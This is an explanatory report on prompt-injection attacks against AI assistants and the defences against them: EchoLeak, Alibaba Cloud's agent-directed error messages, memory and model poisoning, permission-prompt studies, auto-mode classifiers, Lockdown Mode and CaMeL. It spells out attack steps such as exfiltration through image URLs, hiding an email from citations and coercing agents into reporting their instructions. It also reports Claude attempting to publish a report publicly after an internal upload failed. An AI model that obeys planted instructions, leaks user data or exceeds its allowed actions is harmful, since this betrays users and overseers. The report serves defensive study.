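Indirect prompt injection doesn't require a malicious tool or an altered tool definition, because the hostile instruction is in the text that the tool retrieves. In 2025, researchers showed with EchoLeak that an email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private information. In late 2026, Alibaba Cloud put instructions to AI agents in its error messages.

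### From an email to an outside server

To answer an employee's question, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, so text written by an outsider can end up in the prompt.

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to exploit this, which they named EchoLeak. The discoverers' own account is Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. A later analysis is Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*. The data took this path:

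1. The attacker sends an employee an email with no attachment or malware. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot about something else, such as the company's rules on leave. Copilot retrieves the email's text along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks the most sensitive information in its prompt and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
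4. The program displaying the answer tries to load the image, which sends out a request containing that address.
5. The request reaches the attacker's server, which records the address and the private text inside it.

Security specialists call this a zero-click attack. The employee has to use Copilot, but doesn't have to click a link or ask about the email. Aim's first version required a click. Switching to an image removed that step, because browsers request images as soon as a page includes them. Another version worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar website, but the final version didn't require this.

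The attack also depended on Copilot retrieving the email. Such systems often look for passages close in meaning to the question, so an email about one subject would rarely turn up. Aim's researchers wrote a long email that covered several common office subjects, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia doesn't say how often this worked.

The email contained a request for the most sensitive item in the prompt. That item could have come from a retrieved document or from earlier in the conversation, so what an attacker got would have depended partly on what the employee had asked.

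In EchoLeak, data left Copilot through the display of its answer, the same weakness that Rehberger had reported to OpenAI in April 2023. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so someone checking its tools against Willison's three conditions for data theft might have concluded that it had no way to send data out.

### The safeguards that missed it

Microsoft had defences against most of these steps. One was a classifier, a program trained to detect prompt injection in incoming content. It missed the email, which never mentioned an AI and sounded like a request to a colleague. Ravia thinks such classifiers lack good training data because a hidden instruction can take almost any subject, tone or language.

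Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognised only some ways of writing a link. The web page that displayed the answers loaded images only from approved domains, which didn't include the attacker's server. However, one approved domain hosted a Microsoft service that fetched content from other addresses on request, so the data could leave through that service.

Copilot normally cites the sources behind an answer, and a citation of the email might have alerted the employee. But the email included an instruction to its reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

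The link filter and the list of domains were ordinary software with common flaws. If either had worked, it could have stopped the automatic theft, even if the model followed every instruction in the email.

Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it. This is the same confused deputy problem as in the Zapier attack, but Ravia argues that a narrower name makes a narrower defence easier to design. Software could check whether outside text is steering the use of internal data, instead of judging whether an email sounds hostile. Aim developed a product to do this, so it had a commercial reason to promote the idea.

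### Microsoft's fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw was disclosed publicly on 11 June. The official record, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, or critical. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before Copilot reads it. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations.

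SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said in its notice that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft also said that attackers did not reach sensitive user data. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and that Aim knew of none.

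Microsoft was well placed to know, because it runs the servers and can search their records, but outsiders have little evidence to check the statement against. The attack hid its source, so a victim would have had almost nothing to report. The flaw also stayed open for about four months after Aim found it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The demonstration worked on a real product, but their timeline records no attack on a customer. The method also had precedents. In a note on the day of the disclosure, Willison called it an extended variant of the earlier attacks on other products. Ravia claims more specifically that earlier demonstrations either required the user to point the assistant at the malicious text or let the attacker take only very limited data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction.

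Microsoft has since disclosed other Copilot flaws that could leak information. *CVE-2026-42824* describes one that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network, and reports that Microsoft had already fixed it. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another that required no action from customers. Both descriptions are consistent with an attack like EchoLeak but are too general to confirm one.

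### An error message written for an agent

On the night before 1 December 2026, a developer was using an AI agent to check on storage, virtual machines, databases and bills at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computing. The agent used the company's official command-line tool, a program that takes typed commands. After about an hour of normal use, many of its commands began to fail.

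Some of them returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists what it asked the agent to send back:

- the computer's login name and the email address the developer used for saving code,
- its public internet address, and its cloud provider and region if it had one,
- the agent's name and model, taken from settings on the computer,
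- the address of the project's code repository, and
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools.

The text presented this as a routine check. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* ("Alibaba's command-line tool sent agents prompt injection"), the text also threatened to refuse requests from agents that didn't comply and promised to unlock further requests for those that did. This gave an agent trying to finish its task a reason to cooperate, whereas a person would probably have wondered why a question about a storage bill required the agent's full instructions.

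The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, sent none of the data. The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had sent it, and Alibaba hasn't said whether it received any.

The message may not have come from Alibaba, since someone could have tampered with the tool or the connection. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the replies carried a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. The message appeared only when a request contained the exact text that the official tool uses to identify itself. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, which left some doubt until Alibaba acknowledged the practice.

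### What Alibaba agreed to stop

Alibaba Cloud's customer service responded on the social network Weibo on 2 December. It said a user's very frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the agent's environment. The company said the purpose was to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and that it would use the answers only for security.

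Alibaba committed to taking such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to no longer delivering them as prompts. It didn't say what would happen to any data it had already received. Cornelißen found no security notice and no confirmation that the change was in place.

A cloud company has good reasons to look for abusive automated traffic, but Alibaba's explanation doesn't quite match the developer's tests. Alibaba blamed the number of requests, yet a single request could produce the message, even without an access key. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace tied to the developer's set-up. That would explain the mismatch, but nobody has confirmed it.

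About 40 minutes before the developer's calls began to fail, the security researcher James Kettle of PortSwigger published nearly the same text, with the same error code. His AI testing tool had received it from a different website, which was in a private programme that pays researchers for finding flaws. A shared security product could explain the similarity, but that is a guess, and any link between the two incidents is unconfirmed.

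OpenAI's 2023 advice to rely only on trusted tools would not have helped here, because the developer was using the provider's official tool over a genuine connection. A list of approved domains would not have helped either, because the message told the agent to send the data to an address on Alibaba's own domain, which any agent managing an Alibaba account must be able to reach.

Cornelißen argues that the software around a model has to enforce the separation between data and instructions, and cites the security-testing system ARTEX as a warning. ARTEX labelled its tools' output as untrusted, but its model ran a command hidden in that output.

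### Four research attacks in July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) collects four pieces of research from July. All four are demonstrations or measurements, and none reports a theft from a real user.

One of them is a clear case of indirect prompt injection. The researchers connected an email account to an AI agent that keeps notes about its user between conversations, then sent the account emails containing instructions. The emails passed the spam filters. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user. Deleting the email after that doesn't help, because a saved instruction can return in later conversations, as Greshake and colleagues had warned.

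Manifold Security found a different kind of flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real. A malicious extension installed in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, Claude would do this silently. Manifold says it told Anthropic in May and that the flaw still worked eight releases later.

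Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the software security company Semgrep showed that ten doctored training examples were enough to make a downloadable model write code with a hidden security hole, even in response to prompts it had not been trained on. The work took about an hour and cost less than £75. Larger models were easier to poison. The Next Web also describes a related experiment by David Kaplan of the company Origin, who built a model that secretly steals data through an email tool. The instruction was already in the model's weights, so the attack didn't need a malicious web page or email.

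The fourth was PromptArmor's study of changing connectors. The Next Web reports an example from the study, in which Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24 and the number that could destroy data rose from zero to four.

The Next Web considers all of these the same flaw, in which the model behaves properly and the things around it fail. That describes the fake click well, but with a poisoned model, the model itself fails. The two problems need different defences, since a better filter for incoming email would not protect against a model that was already compromised when it arrived.

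### Criminals and invited attackers

The evidence of criminal use in 2026 is thin. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents in this way. This is evidence of intent and effort, but it doesn't establish that anyone has used the tools successfully.

A more concrete case comes from Cloudflare (2026), which runs other people's programs on its network and uses language models to help check them for abuse. In April its security team described a surge in scripts that set up VPNs and proxies, which route internet traffic through another computer. One script contained thousands of lines of repetitive text meant to mislead the AI reviewer. This was a real attempt to manipulate a model in a working product, but the aim was to get past a check rather than to steal data from the reviewer,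 as with the job applicant who hid text in a CV.

None of these cases includes a confirmed theft, but that is only limited reassurance because a successful attack like EchoLeak leaves the victim with little to notice. Evidence of an attack is easier to find when agents keep full records. After the Alibaba incident, Cornelißen advised developers to search their agents' logs from late November for the message's wording, then check whether the agent had read local settings and sent anything back.

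The results of a public contest were more encouraging. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes inviting strangers to email an assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. They posed as administrators, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages, but the secret never leaked. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and had a short list of things it should never do because of an email.

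The 6,000 emails were not independent attempts of equal quality. If they had been, the lack of any successes would put the success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. When Fiu read emails in batches, a few obvious attacks made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks, so Irarrázaval had it read each one separately. After about 500 emails, it also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Attackers also had to overcome Fiu's instructions not to reply to emails, although it was able to. The odds would be different for an attacker who sent a single well-disguised email to an assistant that hadn't been alerted by other attacks, as in EchoLeak. Still, the result is good evidence that a well-trained model can resist a large number of amateur attacks.

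### The same cases without retrieval or a way out

The table asks what would change in each case if the assistant could not retrieve outside text, or if it had no outgoing connection.

| Case | What happened | No retrieval | No outgoing connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | The email never enters the prompt | The image doesn't load, and the private text stays with the employee |
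| Alibaba Cloud | Attempt, no known loss | The agent never receives the message | The agent can't manage the cloud account at all |
| Instructions saved to memory | Demonstration | The email never reaches the agent's memory | Later answers may be wrong, but no data leaves |
| Claude for Chrome | Demonstration | Claude can't read the mailbox | Claude can't send the data, but the malicious extension might |
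| Semgrep's poisoned model | Demonstration | The model still writes insecure code | The model still writes insecure code |
| Kaplan's poisoned model | Demonstration | The model can still steal what the user types | The theft fails |
| Script on Cloudflare | Attempt to mislead a reviewer | The reviewer can't read the script it has to check | The reviewer may still reach the wrong verdict |
| Emails to Fiu | Invited attempts, no leak | The emails never reach Fiu | Fiu can't send the secret to anyone |

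A closed-book version of Copilot might well invent a company's leave policy, and an employee who believed it could miss a deadline. But its prompt wouldn't contain a stranger's email or any internal documents that an attacker could steal.

Removing the connection would have made the tool useless to Alibaba's customer. The agent used that connection to ask about the bill and receive the message, and it would have used the same connection to send the data if it had obeyed.

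Switching off retrieval also doesn't help if users paste in the hostile text themselves. Someone might paste a stranger's email containing hidden instructions into a chat, along with a confidential report. If the chat program loads images from any address, the answer can still leak the report through an image link.

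## The Apple Messages plugin: permission prompts and other people's data

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and send text messages on a Mac. By default it asks the user to approve each message before sending it, the kind of confirmation step that Chat with Code lacked in 2023. Only the user sees the request, though, not the other people in the conversation. New evidence, mostly from programmers, also suggests that people approve nearly everything an assistant shows them.

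### What the plugin reads and sends

The plugin covers iMessage (Apple's messaging service), SMS, and RCS, a newer standard that is replacing SMS. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that it needs a Mac with Apple's own chips and works only in ChatGPT Work or Codex in the desktop app, not in regular chats. ChatGPT can search old conversations, summarise a group chat, draft a reply and send it. OpenAI's suggested requests, listed in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), include finding birthdays in messages and adding them to a calendar.

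Users install the plugin from ChatGPT's plugin directory and then grant several macOS permissions. Sataua (2026) names three of them in the *Fortune* article *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*. AppleScript lets a program send commands to other apps, and Accessibility lets it operate their windows and buttons. Full Disk Access lets it open files that macOS normally keeps away from other programs, including much more than text messages. The privacy company Proton singled out this permission as a wider security concern.

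Reading and sending have different controls. OpenAI says ChatGPT reads messages only when the user's request specifically calls for them, and doesn't index the message history. Before sending, ChatGPT shows the user the message and the recipients. According to iClarified, the user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat", and OpenAI warns about the risk of the second option.

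The approval step matters because anyone who has the user's phone number can put text into Messages. Without the approval step, the plugin would meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. If the user permanently approves a chat, ChatGPT can post to it without further approval, so a hostile member of that chat could try to make it post text from another conversation. This risk is a weakness in the design rather than a reported attack.

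### The people who never see a prompt

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a group chat. Two years ago Chloe wrote in it that she was being treated for depression and asked the others to keep it private. Ben installs the plugin and asks ChatGPT what the group has said about Chloe's next visit. The search might well pick up the old message and put it in the model's prompt. Ben agreed to this when he set up the plugin, but nobody asked Chloe. If Ben only reads messages, the approval step for sending doesn't appear.

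Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told *Fortune* that the people he texts "will never know that I have a third party inside that application". He called the integration "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compared it to spyware. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, found that word a little too strong, because spyware works without the user's permission and this plugin is off until the user turns it on. His objection holds for Ben, who turned the plugin on, but the comparison is closer for Chloe, because a program she didn't approve can read what she wrote.

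Both men were worried about end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the devices at each end can read it. The plugin reads messages on Ben's Mac after the Mac has unscrambled them, so it doesn't break the encryption. Richardson said giving OpenAI or Anthropic this access still loses many of the benefits of encryption, because people use encrypted messaging to keep companies out of the conversation.

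Ben could always have taken a screenshot of Chloe's message or pasted it into ChatGPT. Walsh considers that a breach of trust too, but a different one from letting a third party into the conversation. In practice, someone who takes a screenshot chooses a message and knows what is in it, whereas a search covers years of messages, and Ben may not remember that Chloe's is among them.

In *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, raises the same problem. He points out that we don't always know whether the people we talk to have let a company's chatbot into the conversation. That could do more than embarrass a journalist's source. *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, from the law firm Holland & Hart, raises a similar question for lawyers, who can avoid installing the plugin themselves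 but can't stop a client from installing it.

### What "local" means

According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, OpenAI told TechCrunch that message content stays on the user's computer and that the company doesn't save it to its servers. Users can choose to save conversation data to the cloud. Holland & Hart report that OpenAI says the plugin processes and stores messages locally by default.

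Data described as "stored locally" can still leave the Mac for processing. The models behind ChatGPT normally run in data centres, so the relevant messages presumably have to be sent there for a model to summarise a conversation, even if OpenAI keeps no copy afterwards. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes another Mac feature that works this way, keeping screen captures temporarily on the user's device but processing them on OpenAI's servers.

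OpenAI's promise still rules out the worst case, in which the company would copy every user's message history in advance. It gives Chloe less protection when a single request happens to retrieve her message.

A later feature shows that an assistant can use text messages without reading other people's. On 28 October OpenAI began letting some US subscribers text their "dot", an always-on agent, by iMessage or RCS. The dot can exchange texts only with its owner and has no access to the owner's other conversations. It therefore can't do the sort of task the Messages plugin is for, such as finding a birthday in an old group chat.

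### ChatGPT's permission levels

The Messages plugin has its own choices for sending messages. ChatGPT has had general permission settings for connected apps such as Gmail or Slack since 18 June 2026. These settings first offered three options: always ask, ask before making changes, and ask only before important changes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now lists four.

| Current setting | Reading | Making changes | Closest setting in June |
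|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Always ask |
| Allow read actions | Doesn't ask | Asks | Ask before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions (the default) | Doesn't ask if the risk is low | Doesn't ask if the risk is low, otherwise may ask or refuse | Ask only before important changes |
| Allow all actions | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | None |

Users can choose the last level only for some individual apps or connections, not for their whole account. The names of the levels have also varied, so a colleague's instructions may not match the menu. OpenAI's *Admin controls security and compliance for plugins and apps* lists the options for organisations as "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask".

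The default depends on what counts as low risk. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, editing or deleting a file, changing who can see something, buying something and sharing sensitive personal information. These cover most of what an assistant could change, so the default mainly removes prompts for reading. This is sensible protection against an assistant deleting the wrong file, but it does little for people like Chloe, whose privacy is affected when the assistant reads messages.

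OpenAI explains that these settings control only when ChatGPT asks before using access that an app already has. They don't limit that access, which the user can remove only by disconnecting the app.

### Health data under the general default

In July OpenAI let adults in the United States connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. On 14 September it made new Health connections follow the user's general plugin setting. By default, that setting lets ChatGPT use the health data whenever it seems relevant, without asking each time. ChatGPT still treats some actions as sensitive, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data.

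OpenAI said the change reflected what users were already doing, since more than 70% of Health users had chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. That is a fair reason to offer the option prominently but a weaker reason to make it the default, because up to 30% had not chosen it. People who connect Health now and want to be asked each time have to find the setting and change it. The figure also doesn't distinguish people who weighed the choice from people who were tired of the prompts.

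### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Claude Code used to ask programmers to approve individual commands by default. Before changing this, Anthropic tested how carefully people read such prompts. In August it began replacing most of these requests with auto mode, in which a program called a classifier judges whether each tool call is dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it.

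Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

Adding a person's review to auto mode would probably add little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. That is well below their overall rate, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

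Anthropic sells the product that benefits from this result. The experiment measures only how often the classifier blocks harmful commands, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often it blocks harmless ones, though one customer, Gusto, found that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

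### From programmers to people sending texts

The 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the share of bad text messages that people would catch. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Recognising a dangerous command can also take expertise, whereas anyone can see that ChatGPT is about to text the wrong person. On the other hand, the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, unlike most ChatGPT users.

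The figure was very different in a browser game made by ScaleX, where players approved or denied commands from an AI agent. *Claude Code stops asking about most commands on Friday* (theaimarketingcollective, 2026) reports that across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three. Players also blocked one harmless clean-up command 45% of the time. They were volunteers under time pressure, and the game's author doesn't call it a study. But the gap is easy to explain, since the players knew they were supposed to look for threats, while the testers thought their job was to write code, which is closer to how people use an assistant.

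Tiredness can't explain the whole result either, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. They may already have had the habit of approving prompts, though. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

People also approve requests out of habit outside programming. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user describes approving every request to update pages in Notion, a note-taking and planning app, and asks OpenAI for a way to stop the prompts. The user's suggestions include permanently allowing one particular action or allowing a batch of updates for 30 minutes, both of which are narrower than "Allow all actions". If a misled assistant put one bad update among fifty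 good ones, this user would probably approve it.

The experiment gives good reason to doubt that people using the Messages plugin will read the fiftieth message as carefully as the first. They will probably notice a wrong recipient more often than a wrong or private detail in the middle of a long reply. The customers in the tau-bench examples approved a half-finished exchange and the wrong lamp, even though both had good reason to care about the outcome.

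### The check before a dot acts

Frequent approval is impractical for dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations, often when its owner isn't there to approve its actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let owners set preferences for what a dot may do, and "a separate check before dots act".

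Anthropic has described how Claude Code's auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

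Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, and OpenAI's *Permission modes* warns that it "can make mistakes". Anthropic paid the company Trajectory Labs to test it in July with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without review. Auto-review reduced that by more than two-thirds, to 5.83%, or about 42 of the 720 attempts. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and these figures don't measure the check that dots use.

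No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off.

### Fewer prompts, and who should decide the rest

The best argument for fewer prompts is that people switch off a safeguard that interrupts them too often. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Users also seem to take larger decisions more seriously, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

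On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

One argument against letting software approve a model's actions is that the checker is often a model too, with some of the same weaknesses. Attackers can write text to fool it, as Aim's researchers did with Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak. An attacker who finds a gap in a classifier can use it against everyone who relies on it, whereas a careless person approves only one bad action at a time. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode with invented cases, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

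Responsibility is harder to settle. The company that sells the agent usually also builds the check, and it loses customers if the check blocks too much. Another option is to rely on the user's confirmation, but Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, written about an earlier ChatGPT agent, objects that this leaves the user to sort out the trade-offs.

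A program may also lack the information it needs. Anthropic improved auto mode mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public or private. Text messages rarely come with labels like that. Ben may remember that Chloe's illness was a secret, but a classifier would have to infer it from a two-year-old conversation. Ben is the better judge if ChatGPT prompts him at the right moment and he reads what it shows him. Chloe would be better still, but she can object only if Ben tells her about the plugin.

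## Lockdown Mode and other limits on what a misled model can do

A person or classifier that judges each action will let some bad ones through. Before the model reads anything, a product can also remove the actions an attacker would need, so that safety depends less on whether the model follows a hidden instruction. OpenAI does this in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and opened to all logged-in users on 4 June.

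### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode targets the last step of data theft by limiting the requests ChatGPT can send. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists these effects:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
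| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editor | No network access |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can work on files the user uploads |
| Memory and conversation sharing | No change |
| Codex, the coding agent | No change to its network access |

The limit on browsing would have stopped the 2023 theft of email through the WebPilot and Zapier plugins. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server would never have received the web address containing the stolen text. The limit on images blocks the route that EchoLeak used in Microsoft's Copilot.

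OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls these limits deterministic. Ordinary software applies them the same way whatever the model writes, so an email that misleads the model can't bypass them. OpenAI turned off some features completely because it couldn't give strong guarantees for them.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model. A stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain hidden instructions, and OpenAI warns that these could make an answer wrong. If a doctored CV contains such instructions, Lockdown Mode helps keep the other applicants' details from leaking, but the model may still recommend the wrong person.

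OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode will prevent all data theft. It says data could still leak through apps that remain switched on, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but leaves them to judge when that's safe.

### Apps under Lockdown Mode

On personal accounts, and on business accounts that customers set up themselves, Lockdown Mode blocks apps from contacting outside services or changing anything in them when doing so would conflict with its protections. It also disables ChatGPT's finance and shopping-agent features.

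Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app in a workspace that an administrator manages, because some employees need apps to do their jobs. Larger organisations choose which apps to keep on, so two people who both have Lockdown Mode on may have very different protection.

OpenAI advises administrators against using any app the organisation doesn't trust, and against letting even a trusted app make changes that an attacker might see. For example, a comment on a public code project could reveal a secret to anyone who reads the page, while only colleagues would see a note in a private channel. Reading from a trusted app is less risky because it changes nothing, but it can supply the private data that an attacker wants to send out by another route.

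### Temporary chats still aren't closed-book

Since 27 August, temporary chats have been non-personalised by default and use no memory, custom instructions or plugins. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can choose a personalised temporary chat instead, but only before they send the first message.

A non-personalised chat can't search the user's mailbox through a plugin, so there is less data to leak. But the option is mainly meant to keep the chat separate from the user's history and out of OpenAI's training, and it doesn't limit outgoing requests as Lockdown Mode does. OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT may use in later conversations.

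Neither option guarantees a closed-book answer. Lockdown Mode still lets ChatGPT read stored web pages, and in some workspaces it leaves apps running. Temporary chats can use custom GPTs, whose actions can send data to another company, though most users lose custom GPTs on 11 December. Temporary chats may also search the web. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says searches can start automatically, even for people who haven't signed in, and lists no exception for temporary chats.

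Organisations can get closer to closed-book generation. OpenAI says that if an administrator disables search for a group of employees, ChatGPT won't run searches even when those employees ask. If apps and other tools are also off and no files are uploaded, the answers would come from the model's weights and the prompt.

### Training, filtering and restricting

The main ways to defend an assistant against hidden instructions are to train the model to resist them, filter what it reads, and restrict what it can do.

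Training changes the model's weights so that it gives less authority to text from a tool than to the user's request. This inconveniences users the least because it removes no features, and it protects every product that runs on the model. However, it only makes the model less likely to obey instructions in a tool's text. Most companies that build on a model also have to rely on its maker for this training. As Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, they can't retrain a model whose weights they don't have.

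A filter, which removes or rewrites anything in incoming text that looks like an attack, is easier to add to an existing product. Simpler methods leave the text alone but mark it as coming from outside, or repeat the user's request after it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that these methods generally still depend on behaviour a model has learned, so they can't offer hard guarantees. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that filters that score well against a fixed set of attacks often let far more through when attackers can revise their text after seeing what works.

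Restrictions don't require anyone to recognise an attack, but the developer or the software has to determine in advance what the assistant should be allowed to do. This is simple for a blanket rule such as Lockdown Mode's ban on live requests. It is harder for an assistant that has to send email, because the same tool can send a reminder or a stolen document.

### CaMeL and a reminder for Bob

One system that tries to tell those two emails apart is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

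1. The request goes to a planning model, which knows what tools exist but never sees the email.
2. The planning model turns the request into a short program. In simplified form:

```python
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message, returns="email address")
send_email(to=address, text="See you at the meeting tomorrow")
```

3. CaMeL's software runs the first line, stores the email, and tags it as untrusted.
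4. On the second line, the software gives the email to another model, the reader, which has no tools. It accepts only an email address as the reader's answer.
5. The software tags this address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
6. Before running the third line, the software checks its rule for sending email. If the address is on a list the user trusts, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

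Suppose a stranger sent the latest email and hid an instruction in it to forward the whole inbox. The model that reads the email may try to follow the instruction, but it can't call a tool. The planning model wrote the program before the email was opened, and the program has no step that forwards anything.

The attacker could still get the reader model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, and the CaMeL paper showed that it was vulnerable to this trick. CaMeL adds a tag marking the address as coming from an untrusted email, and its rules keep the software from sending anything there without checking. Tags can also record who may read a piece of data, so a rule could stop a salary file from going to an outsider, even a familiar contact.

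An attacker can still influence choices that are already in the program. For example, a user might ask the assistant to delete a calendar entry if an email says the meeting is off. A false email can then get the entry deleted unless a rule prevents it. Tallam and Miller add that a summary may repeat a hidden instruction to the user, who then carries it out. Data can also leak indirectly. If a program fetches a web page a secret number of times, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

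CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step to email the outsider.

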